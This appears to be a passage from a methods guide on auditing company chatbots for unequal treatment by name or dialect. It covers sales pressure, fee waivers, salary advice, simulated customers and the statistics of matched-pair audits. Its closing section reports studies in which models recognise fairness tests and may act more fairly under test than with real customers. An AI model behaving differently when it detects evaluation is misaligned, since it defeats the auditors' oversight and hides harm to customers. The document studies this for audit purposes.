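The largest commercial trial doesn't address tailoring by group either. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to different sales chatbots. Among visitors who used the chat, a model trained on sales conversations produced 21.6% more conversions (mostly purchases and bookings) than a general model with the same interface and instructions. Tannenbaum's company sells the sales-trained model, so the figure needs an independent check. If it is roughly right, differences in how a chatbot writes can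 affect what customers spend. A company that finds its messages put more pressure on some groups than others therefore has reason to check its purchase, cancellation and payment records for financial harm, which it can't infer from the wording alone.

### Features for sales, retention and debt collection

An auditor of a company's chatbot would do better to look for specific tactics than to rely on a general index:

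| Feature | Sales | Retention | Debt collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | "This price ends tonight" | "Your discount is gone once you cancel" | "Pay by 5 p.m. today" |
| Warning | Says that the cheaper product may disappoint | Lists everything the customer will lose | Mentions her credit record or a lawsuit |
| Emotional appeal | "You deserve this" | "We'd hate to lose you" | "You gave us your word" |
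| Persistence | Recommends the product again after a "no" | Makes another offer after a clear request to cancel | Asks again after she says that she can't pay |
| Omission | Barely describes the cheaper product | Doesn't explain how to cancel | Doesn't mention a payment plan |

Concrete features are also easier to agree on. Pauli and colleagues' raters, who judged which text was warmer or more practical, often disagreed. The two people who coded farewell tactics for De Freitas and colleagues agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of at least 0.91 for every app, though they had developed the categories themselves. Salvi and colleagues had three models code each book description and counted a tactic only if all three found it. The combined results closely matched those of human coders. Agreement was weakest for flat descriptions of the alternatives, which were among the best predictors of what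 people chose. Comparing the number of words about each option is a cruder but reliable check.

Whether a deadline or warning is true matters as much as whether it appears. A late payment may harm the borrower's credit record, so a chatbot that warned only Emily Walsh of this would be withholding useful information from Lakisha Washington. The auditor should check each statement against the company's records and count false warnings, true warnings and repetitions separately. Repetitions need their own count because repeating an accurate warning mostly adds pressure.

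Sales benchmarks can supply test conversations but not a ready-made measure of pressure. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores how well a model sells to simulated customers, for example by whether it settles an objection or agrees on a next step. The model gets credit only if the customer's replies show progress, so a chatbot that put heavy pressure on a customer without success would score low.

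In debt collection, the auditor should score the opening of a message separately from the demand. *A Diverse and Effective Retrieval-Based Debt Collection System with Expert Knowledge* (2025) describes a bank's system that, when a debtor mentions losing her job, first expresses sympathy and then continues with the standard collection strategy. Averaging the score over the whole message would make the message look mild. An auditor who finds less pressure in one group's messages should also check what the chatbot conceded in them, since it could be gentle with a borrower because it has already given in to her. *Everyone is unique* (2026) tested 16 models as debt collectors and found that they often conceded too much to get a superficial agreement.

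## Measuring offers, advice and leniency

If a message politely refuses to waive a $30 late fee, the borrower still has to pay it. To compare what customers get, an auditor has to turn each free-text reply into answers she can count, such as whether the lender waived the fee.

### A coding sheet for the late fee

| Question | What to record | How to settle unclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot waive the fee? | Yes, in part, no, or no decision | "I've noted your request" is no decision |
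| How much did it waive? | Dollars, with 0 for a refusal | Record credit toward a future fee separately |
| What conditions did it set? | Each thing she must do to get the waiver | Advice that she is free to ignore is not a condition |
| Did it demand proof? | Each document it asked for | Include documents that the lender already has |
| Which options did it mention? | Yes or no for each: new due date, payment plan, automatic payment | A link to a general help page doesn't count |
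| Did it send her elsewhere? | The phone line, web page or department | Note whether the chatbot could have handled the request itself |
| What changed in her account? | The credit and any new due date | Use the lender's records, not the reply |

Suppose the chatbot answers, "I can take $15 off if you enroll in automatic payment today. For the rest, please send a letter from your employer." The auditor would record a partial waiver of $15, one condition, one demand for proof and one option mentioned. She would also record that the reply left out the payment plan and the new due date. The people who code the replies shouldn't see the customer's name, and two of them should code the same sample so the auditor can find any rules they interpret differently.

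Haq and Saldías argue that stalling a user with a needless request for clarification amounts to refusing, because it denies the service and creates extra work. For a fee waiver, it is better to code the two separately, because a borrower who answers the request may still get her money back, and the auditor can compare how many do in each group.

A study of human store clerks shows why the sheet should distinguish degrees of concession. For *Discriminatory Enforcement of Consumer Contracts*, Furth-Matzkin (2022) sent 19 trained testers to 59 Chicago stores to return about 200 items of unworn clothing without a receipt, although every store's policy required one. Clerks offered an immediate refund to 9% of white testers and 2% of Black testers. They offered some concession, whether a refund, store credit or an exchange, to 74% of white testers and 59% of Black testers. An auditor who counted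 only refunds would have found a 7-point gap, based on roughly a dozen refunds, and missed the 15-point gap in concessions overall. *Racial Discrimination in Retailers' Willingness to Accept Returns* (2025), the published version of the study, reports that the disparities grew after testers asked to speak to management.

### Why refusals belong in the average

Suppose the lender's chatbot can waive all or half of the $30 fee, and the auditor sends the same 100 requests, with varying payment records, under each name:

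| | Full waiver | Half waiver | Refusal | Average among waivers | Average over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Walsh | 40 | 40 | 20 | $22.50 | $18 |
| Lakisha Washington | 40 | 0 | 60 | $30 | $12 |

Washington seems to do better than Walsh among the requests that led to a waiver, but over all requests she gets $6 less. In 40 cases with a weaker payment record, the chatbot waived half the fee for Walsh and none of it for Washington. Counting only the requests that led to a waiver leaves out Washington's refusals in those cases, while Walsh's half waivers lower Walsh's average.

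The overall average equals the share of requests granted times the average waiver among those granted, which is 0.8 × $22.50 = $18 for Walsh and 0.4 × $30 = $12 for Washington. The auditor should report all three figures, along with a test of whether chance could explain the gap. The auditor also needs a rule for replies that give no decision. Counting them as $0 is reasonable if the borrower ends up paying the fee.

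### Checking promises against the account

A chatbot may write "I've waived your fee" without instructing the billing system to waive it. It may also credit the account without telling the borrower, who might then pay money she no longer owes. If the chatbot promised waivers equally often under both names but carried out fewer of Washington's, an auditor who read only the replies would conclude that it treated the two women alike.

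The account record isn't enough by itself either. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks for AI agents. An agent passes a task if the final database matches the expected one. Passing had little to do with how people rated the conversation on qualities such as efficiency and effort. A pass also doesn't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal.

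An outside auditor usually can't see the lender's records. She should then describe her results as promised waivers.

### Outcome, process and interpersonal treatment

Researchers who study service recovery, the way companies respond after failing a customer, separate the outcome of a complaint from the process and the interpersonal treatment. In the late-fee example, the outcome is the amount waived and any conditions attached. The process includes demands for proof, transfers and the number of messages needed to get an answer. Interpersonal treatment covers tone and respect.

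*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used this division to score seven models on simulated complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery services. An LLM judge scored each part of a conversation from 1 to 5. The models consistently scored higher on outcome than on process or interpersonal treatment, so an auditor who measures only money would miss the two areas where these chatbots did worse.

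The models often offered money before they had learned much about the complaint. Qwen3-32B did so in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed about 19% of the relevant facts. A chatbot that makes an offer this early has little information beyond the opening message and the account, so a name or a dialect could have more influence. Ng and colleagues did not compare customers by group, so they did not test this.

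They did vary how customers behaved, and found that highly aggressive customers could make the agents too accommodating. If a lender's chatbot grants waivers to borrowers who insist, and one group insists less often, that group will get fewer waivers even if the chatbot ignores names, which could be a disparate impact.

### Audits of refunds and fee waivers

No published audit appears to have sent a company's chatbot the same request for a refund, fee waiver or discount under different customers' names and compared what the chatbot granted. The closest study, *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), tested how writing style affects decisions on financial complaints. Priest had two models rewrite real complaints from US consumers, each in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, education levels, social classes and places. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that outputs probabilities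 instead of text, then chose between no action, a remedy without money and a remedy with money.

On 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, styles that suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status writer did slightly better. The largest gap in the rate of monetary remedies was 0.47 percentage points, between the college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini. That model awarded money in only 8.6% of cases, so the gap meant about 5% fewer awards for writers who sounded less educated.

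The gaps were small even though the models' decisions depended on what the complaints said. Priest edited 200 complaints to add a documented bank error with a dollar loss, or to make the problem the customer's own fault. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often when the bank was at fault than when the customer was.

The style of a complaint affected individual customers more than the gaps between groups suggest. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% with GPT-5-mini. Most of these differences canceled out across groups, so they are better evidence of arbitrary decisions than of discrimination. Some rewrites had changed a relevant fact, but the differences persisted after Priest excluded the rewrites that two other models had flagged for this.

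Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94%. It also reversed two of Jev's gaps, so a lender that tries this should repeat the audit afterwards.

These results apply only partly to the late-fee example. The styles did not signal race or gender, and the models returned a label instead of a message. The label included no amount, conditions or demand for proof. The prompt also included how often companies had given each remedy, which may have kept the rates for different styles similar.

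### Prices that varied with a name

The best-known result about dollar amounts comes from *What's in a Name?* (2024), in which Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked GPT-4-1106-preview, a long-outdated version of GPT-4, how much a user should offer for a bicycle. The prompt named the seller but gave no details about the bicycle. The average suggested offer was $154 when the seller had a white-sounding name and $74 when the seller had a Black-sounding name. Nyarko rounds these figures to $150 and $75 in Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024).

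Most of the racial gap came from the offers to white men:

| Seller's name suggests | Average suggested offer |
|---|---|
| A white man | $226 |
| A Black man | $86 |
| A white woman | $81 |
| A Black woman | $61 |

When the prompt gave the bicycle's model and year, the averages were $342 for white-sounding names and $338 for Black-sounding ones. When it also gave a market value of $500, both averages were $394. For a house, however, adding a description and location created a racial gap, and GPT-4 sometimes wrote that it had assumed the white seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood.

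The full audit used 42 prompts about purchases, hiring, elections, chess and sports, with 40 names and 100 repetitions of each combination. Names associated with Black women got the worst results overall. GPT-4 failed to give a usable number in 0.04% of replies, but on the house prompt without details, this happened 31 times with Black-sounding names and 12 times with white-sounding ones. The researchers replaced each missing answer with the median for the same group, because the name may affect whether a model answers, so dropping those replies could bias the comparison.

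A low offer here hurts the seller, who isn't in the conversation, whereas a lender's chatbot writes to the person affected. A late fee also has a stated figure, which should reduce differences in the amount but doesn't settle whether to waive the fee. A chatbot that chooses its own retention discounts, with no figure in its instructions, is more like the bicycle case.

Not every audit finds such gaps. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran compared hiring, lending and medical triage applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking for ratings instead of rankings affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

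### Salary advice and negotiating priorities

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, found clear gender gaps in the advice newer models give users. In their first experiment, they sent 6,000 open-ended requests for help with a job negotiation. The user was a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, in one of three occupations. The prompts resembled those professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach, and deliberately gave little information about the user. On average, the models recommended salaries $2,408 higher for men than for women.

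The advice also covered different topics for women and men. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support. Advice to men contained 61% of the mentions of stock options or equity and 89% of the mentions of client engagement. Standard benefits such as health insurance came up about equally often for both.

The second experiment signaled gender only through pronouns and white-sounding first names. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 20,000 queries. They recommended a salary and ranked 25 terms of employment by how important they were to negotiate. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. The average gap was $5,820, but Born and colleagues put little weight on it because it depends on how much each model counts toward the average.

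| Term to negotiate | Odds ratio, women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Salary increase | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the term higher for women. As a rough guide, if remote work had a 50% chance of reaching the top half of a man's list, a ratio of 2.32 would give it about a 70% chance on a woman's list. For equity, a ratio of 0.61 would lower a 50% chance to about 38%. The differences also followed stereotypes. Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults whether they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver, and the terms the models favored for women tended to be the ones people associated with caregivers.

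The design probably made the models rely more on gender. The prompts included almost nothing else about the candidate, and a ranking has to put one option first even if the model favors it only slightly. A woman who says she wants a promotion might get advice that depends far less on her name. The first experiment did find a similar pattern without a ranking, but it stated the user's gender outright. Neither experiment measured what people did with the advice.

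### Options left unmentioned

A customer can compare a price with what a friend paid, but she will find it much harder to notice that a chatbot has steered her priorities, because each suggestion may be reasonable and she has no correct list to compare it with. Born and colleagues point out that users rarely see the advice given to someone otherwise identical to them, and that stereotyped advice can look like good personalization. For example, a bank's chatbot could tell women about budgeting tools and men about investment accounts without giving either group a bad answer.

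People who review replies one at a time may miss the pattern too. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people cases in which AI agents made different everyday choices depending on the group they were playing. In one case, agents playing women were more likely than agents playing men to set off a siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as overly fearful, while another found it realistic. The researchers had searched for such cases, so their count of 506 doesn't measure how common the problem is.

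Counting the options a reply offers is more reliable than asking reviewers whether it looks biased. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) explains that fair housing groups do something similar when they compare the areas and properties an agent recommends to each of their paired testers. It also describes an audit of GPT-4 by Liu and colleagues, in which the default housing recommendations were closest to those for white people. Auditors can check whether one group gets the default advice by also testing a version of the customer's message with no name.

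For the late fee, the auditor should first list every option the borrower qualifies for, then record whether each reply explains, only names or omits each one. Comparing only the total number of options can miss a difference, such as when the chatbot tells Walsh about a free change of due date and Washington about a payment plan with interest. The record shows which borrowers were told about each option, but whether leaving one out is unlawful is a separate question.

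### Conversations of several turns

Walsh's later messages respond to what the chatbot offered her, so the auditor can't replay her whole conversation under Washington's name.

One solution is to script the follow-up messages. Furth-Matzkin's testers all asked for a manager if the clerk didn't immediately offer a refund. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) describes a similar test of models that respond to speech. The researchers chose cases in which every model had first answered no, then pushed back over four more turns and recorded how often and how quickly the answer changed. Older men had to push back more before Qwen2.5 changed its answer, while the differences with GLM-4-Voice were mainly by gender. A test of first answers alone would have found no difference in these cases. For the late fee, the scripted follow-up could be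 "Is there nothing you can do? I've never missed a due date before," which would make sense after almost any refusal.

Another solution is to freeze the conversation. The auditor takes a real exchange up to, for example, the borrower's third message, changes only the name in the account record, and has the chatbot write the next reply many times. This isolates the effect of the name at that point, but it can't reveal differences that would have built up earlier, such as an extra refusal in the chatbot's first two replies to Washington. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in longer conversations, biased replies came and went instead of steadily increasing. The auditor should therefore freeze the conversation at several points.

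### Simulated customers

An auditor can compare whole conversations by having a second language model play the customer, with the same facts and goal each time, and recording the final waiver. She can run thousands of conversations cheaply this way, but simulated customers differ from real ones. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated customers with people on the same tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave complete information too early, and tended to change course without objecting when the agent made a mistake. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers.

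Simulated customers are also slow to lose interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a model each conversation up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the real one. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could be impatient or uninterested did not fix this, because it made the eventual buyers too reluctant. An audit with customers like these could miss a difference in how a chatbot treats borrowers who argue or give up.

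The choice of simulator can also change the size of a concession. In the study by Ng and colleagues, GPT-5 offered an average of $52.90 to customers played by GPT-5 and $36.00 to those played by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Five repeated runs with the GPT-5 customers gave averages between $49.40 and $54.70, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. An auditor should use at least two simulators and check whether the gap between groups has the same direction with each.

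Simulated customers are a worse substitute for real ones in some groups than in others. Seshadri and colleagues compared an agent's success rate with simulated customers to its rate with real customers at each level of task difficulty. The two rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

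In an audit of names, the auditor should hide the name from the model that plays the customer and put it only in the account record that the chatbot receives. Otherwise the model may play Lakisha Washington as angrier or more apologetic than Emily Walsh, and that difference in tone could cause any gap in waivers. This method doesn't work for dialect, because the dialect is in the customer's own messages. Real speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) should therefore take part in at least some of the conversations.

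## Separating real gaps from noise and from effects of the test

Suppose the auditor sends the lender's chatbot 4,000 requests to waive a late fee, half with white-sounding names and half with Black-sounding names. The chatbot waives the fee for 62% of the requests with white-sounding names and 57% of those with Black-sounding names. The five-point gap could come from a real difference in treatment, from chance, or from how she built the test.

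### Counting names instead of replies

The simplest calculation treats all the replies as independent. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the gap, is then

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 2,000 + 0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0155

or 1.55 percentage points. The gap is z = 5 ÷ 1.55 ≈ 3.2 standard errors from zero. If the chatbot treated the groups alike, luck would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 800 audits.

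But the auditor used only 20 names per group and collected 100 replies to each. If something about the name Emily, such as the age it suggests, makes the chatbot lenient, all 100 replies to Emily will be more likely to grant a waiver. The within-name correlation, ρ, is the share of all variation that lies between names. With waiver rates near 60%, even a ρ of 0.05 means that the rates for individual names vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

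Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the standard correction for texts that come in clusters. It multiplies the variance by the design effect, where *B* is the number of replies per name:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*B* − 1) = 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95

The standard error grows by a factor of √5.95, or about 2.44, from 1.55 to 3.8 points. The z-score for the 5-point gap is then 5 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 1.3, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 19% of audits. Each group's 2,000 replies contain only as much information as 336 independent ones.

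The auditor has to estimate ρ from her own replies. In this example, any value above about 0.017 would make the gap statistically insignificant. Correlations can be much higher when the clusters are prompts. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones.

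A small number of names also makes the standard error uncertain. In one of Anglin's simulations, 20 people had each written about 30 texts, and 95% intervals that used only the design effect contained the true value 93.0% of the time. Also correcting for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%. The late-fee auditor can deal with both problems by calculating one waiver rate per name and comparing the two sets of 20 rates with a t-test.

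### More names and more requests

Collecting more replies to the same 40 names would barely help. The table assumes that the gap stays at five points and ρ at 0.05.

| Names per group | Replies per name | Design effect | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5.95 | 3.8 points | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 3.5 points | 1.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.95 | 2.2 points | 2.3 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.45 | 1.9 points | 2.7 |

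Generating ten times as many replies would reduce the standard error by only 0.3 points, while spreading the original 2,000 replies over 200 names would halve it. This approach is limited by how many names clearly suggest the right group.

Requests need the same variety, because the gap may vary between them. The chatbot might favor white-sounding names by 15 points when the borrower mentions a late paycheck and not at all when she mentions a hospital bill. If the gap has a standard deviation of 8 points across requests, this variation contributes 8 ÷ √5 ≈ 3.6 points of standard error in an audit with five request templates, and 1.1 points in an audit with fifty. Both groups receive the same requests, so a request that is easy to grant raises both waiver rates and cancels out of the gap. *Who Gets Named* points out that the usual design effect would be the wrong correction for this kind of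 comparison.

A mixed-effects model can account for variation among both names and requests by treating each set as a sample from a larger population. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described the mistake of ignoring this variation, according to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026). Accounting for it can change an audit's conclusions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had models answer up to 116 survey questions for each of 2,700 biographical profiles. When the analysis accounted for repeated questions and profiles, the large effects of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

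The z of 3.2 is still valid for a narrower question, whether the chatbot treats these 20 white-sounding names better than these 20 Black-sounding ones. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, draws a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating which of the two an evaluation measures. A lender's customers have thousands of different names, so the wider question is the one that matters to them.

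If an LLM judge scores the replies, the choice of judge is another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyzed a safety test in which differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. This source of error is probably smaller in a matched-pair audit, which measures the gap between two groups instead of an average score, because a judge that is equally harsh on both groups won't affect the gap. Even so, it is better to spend money on a second judge than on running the same one eight times.

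### Placebo comparisons

A placebo comparison directly shows how large a gap can arise without any group difference. The auditor collects replies to two sets of 20 white-sounding names and analyzes them as if they were different groups. With the correlation in this example, the two sets would differ by at least five points about 19% of the time. If she sees placebo gaps of five points, she has little reason to attribute the original gap to race.

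She can run a similar check on the original data by shuffling the group labels among the 40 names, keeping each name's 100 replies together. Shuffling the labels among individual replies would test only whether names matter at all, which is a weaker claim than saying race matters.

The placebo must use the same statistic as the real comparison. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier draft of their paper *AgentFairBench*, which tests how models decide on job applications, loans and medical cases, had not done this. The draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they had interpreted as substantial disparity.

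The gap between the highest and lowest of six groups tends to be larger than the gap between two repeated runs, even if the model treats every group the same. Similarly, the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by 4.1 on average, while two fair dice differ by only 1.9. For normally distributed scores, the expected ratio of the two gaps is 2.25, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six groups with two runs. When Morla and colleagues compared the six-group gap with the gap among six repeated runs, the number of results above the noise level fell from 32 of 40 to 10. In those 10, the model's repeated runs were so nearly identical that the ratio meant little.

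### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who compares nine features of the replies across four pairs of groups runs 36 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, she should expect 1.8 false alarms even if the chatbot treats everyone alike. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. The same problem affects audits of negotiating advice like the one by Born and colleagues, which compared 25 terms of employment.

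The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.0014. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*th with *k* × 0.05 ÷ 36, and reports every gap up to the last one whose p-value falls below its threshold. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.002 and 0.004, and the rest are above 0.05, she reports three gaps, because the thresholds for those three are 0.0014, 0.0028 and 0.0042. With Bonferroni, she would report only the first. The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows up to 5% of the gaps she reports to be false, on average.

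Neither method corrects a standard error that is too small. Without an adjustment for clustering, the late-fee result has a p-value of 0.0013, which is below even the Bonferroni threshold for 36 tests. The auditor has to adjust for clustering before applying either method.

Morla and colleagues tested 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt style, using three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. After Benjamini-Hochberg correction, four remained significant, all in hiring. In each of them, white men's names got the lowest scores, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. A stricter correction would leave three, and counting some overlapping data twice would give six. The audit used only five names per group, so we can't tell whether the models were reacting to white men or to those five names. The results do suggest that auditors should test for gaps in both directions.

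### How small a gap the audit can find

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest real gap that an audit would usually find. For an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% threshold, the formula is

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

With 20 names per group, the minimum detectable gap is 2.8 × 3.8, or about 10.6 points. The late-fee audit was therefore unlikely to detect a five-point gap, so a null result would not be reassuring. With 200 names and 10 replies each, the minimum falls to 5.2 points.

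Testing more features increases the smallest gap an audit can reliably detect. With a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests, the original audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searched for 30 to 190 possible biases in each model, included a Bonferroni correction when calculating its minimum detectable effects. An auditor can avoid most of this increase by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the waiver rate for Black-sounding and white-sounding names, and treating the others as leads to follow up.

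An auditor can test whether the audit works in practice by planting a disparity. She could use the two placebo sets of names, where the real gap should be close to zero, and secretly instruct the chatbot to refuse a random 8% of requests from one set. Since it would otherwise have waived the fee in about 62% of those cases, this creates a gap of about five percentage points. She then runs the whole audit, including the coding of replies, and checks whether it reports a gap of about that size. Editing the final spreadsheet to create the gap would be easier, but would test only the statistics.

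### Showing that a gap is small

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the gap is large unless the data show that it is small. The auditor chooses a margin before collecting data, calculates the 90% confidence interval for the gap, and concludes that the gap is smaller than the margin only if the whole interval lies within that margin of zero. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

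Suppose the lender sets a margin of three points. The original audit gives a 90% interval from −1.2 to 11.2 points, so it shows neither that a gap exists nor that any gap is small. A larger audit that found a gap of 0.5 points with a standard error of 1 would give an interval from −1.1 to 2.1, which passes because it lies entirely within three points of zero.

The margin should reflect the harm a gap would do. If 100,000 Black borrowers a year ask for a waiver, a three-point gap means 3,000 fewer waivers and $90,000 in extra fees, which the lender may not consider small. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) used a margin of two points and a stricter 99% interval to compare a detector's accuracy for male and female speakers. Its description of a pass as "a genuine absence of group-dependent effects" overstates the result, because a pass rules out only gaps larger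 than two points.

### An audit of 40,726 requests

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used nearly all of these checks in one study. They started from a puzzling result in Lukk's test of how models distribute aid money. The models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some groups when ranking requests side by side. If a test's format can reverse its result, differences in format might explain why earlier audits of the same models disagree.

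Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). They paired each of 12 invented profiles per domain with 40 names, five for each combination of race and gender. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four applications, with ties allowed.

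They planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three formats and three domains. None remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and the reversal did not appear. But the main test they had chosen was too imprecise to rule out the reversal, so their argument depends on the equivalence tests. They took the margins for those tests from Lukk's results, using his gap for Black applicants (0.090 rating points) and his gap for Asian applicants (0.067 rank positions).

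| Black-sounding compared with white-sounding names | Gap | 95% interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 | 0.090 |
| Lending, rating | +0.045 points | 0.016 to 0.074 | 0.090 |
| Triage, rating | +0.003 points | −0.015 to 0.021 | 0.090 |
| Hiring, ranking | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Hiring, yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 | None set |

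The ratings in all three domains and the hiring rankings fall within their margins. For hiring ratings, the 95% interval extends just past the margin, but the equivalence test uses the 90% interval, which ends at 0.084. The lending result shows that a small gap can still differ from zero. That gap favored Black-sounding names and was clearly significant before the correction for 36 tests. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their ratings are compatible with a small, consistent advantage of this kind.

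The evidence on rankings is weaker. The first hiring sample was inconclusive, so the researchers collected 12,000 more ranked positions. They disclosed this and fixed the margin before collecting the extra data, which makes the result easier to trust. In lending and triage, the smallest gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively. Both are well above the margin, so a penalty as large as Lukk's could still exist there.

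They also planted gaps of four sizes in the triage rankings. The audit measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, both clearly different from zero. It measured 0.10 as 0.08 and 0.05 as 0.03, but could not distinguish either from zero. These results confirm that the audit could detect large disparities, but not that it could detect ones as small as Lukk's. When they ran Lukk's aid requests on the five models, the gaps had the same directions as in his study, but neither was statistically significant.

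Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data are not precise enough to say which effect is really larger. An auditor who always listed the white-sounding name first could mistake the effect of list order for racial bias.

One of their side tests produced a false alarm. When they reworded the instructions, Black-sounding names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. But their schedule had assigned those names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white-sounding names. Comparing the same applications reduced the gap to 0.01. The late-fee auditor could make the same mistake if she drops replies that her software can't read and this leaves one group with more of the difficult requests.

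The yes-or-no result is the most relevant to a fee waiver, and its interval of half a point either side is far narrower than any in the late-fee example. Results also varied little between names, so having five per group was less of a limitation than it might have been. But the study tested ratings, decisions and rankings, not free text, so it provides no evidence about tone, the options a message mentions or persuasive pressure. It also signaled groups only through names and used short prompts without a company's instructions.

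### Whether models recognize a test

A model that recognizes a fairness test may behave better than it would with a real customer. Lukk compared obvious tests, in which only the applicants' names differed, with disguised ones, in which their stories differed too. When the models divided $10,000 among several applicants in the obvious tests, they overwhelmingly split the money equally, and the racial gap was $36. In the disguised tests, the gap was $121.

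To test recognition directly, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a separate session, a request it had answered and asked what the request was for. The model either chose from a list of possible answers or answered in its own words. The table shows how often the models called the request a test of fairness or bias.

| What the request contained | Chosen from a list | In the model's own words |
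|---|---|---|
| One application under names of four races | 100% | 89% |
| One application under four names from one group, with different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Four different applications, with names of four races | 70% | 2% |
| Four different applications, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% |

The models identified the standard side-by-side test nearly every time. But choosing from a list made them too likely to answer "fairness test", which they did for 74% of requests that contained no racial comparison. Their descriptions in their own words are therefore a better guide, though a model may detect more than it mentions. Identifying a test when asked also doesn't show that the model had detected it while answering the original request.

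Recognizing the test may not be why the models treated otherwise identical applications equally. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models gave tied ranks to every set of such applications, including those that differed only in a hobby. When the instructions allow ties, these results can be explained without assuming a hidden preference. Such a comparison provides almost no information about bias, whether or not the model recognizes the test.

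A matched-pair audit of a chatbot avoids the most obvious sign of a test because each session contains only one borrower. A session may still look artificial for other reasons, such as an account with no history. The auditor can reduce this risk by replaying real past requests with new names and using the company's full system prompt.

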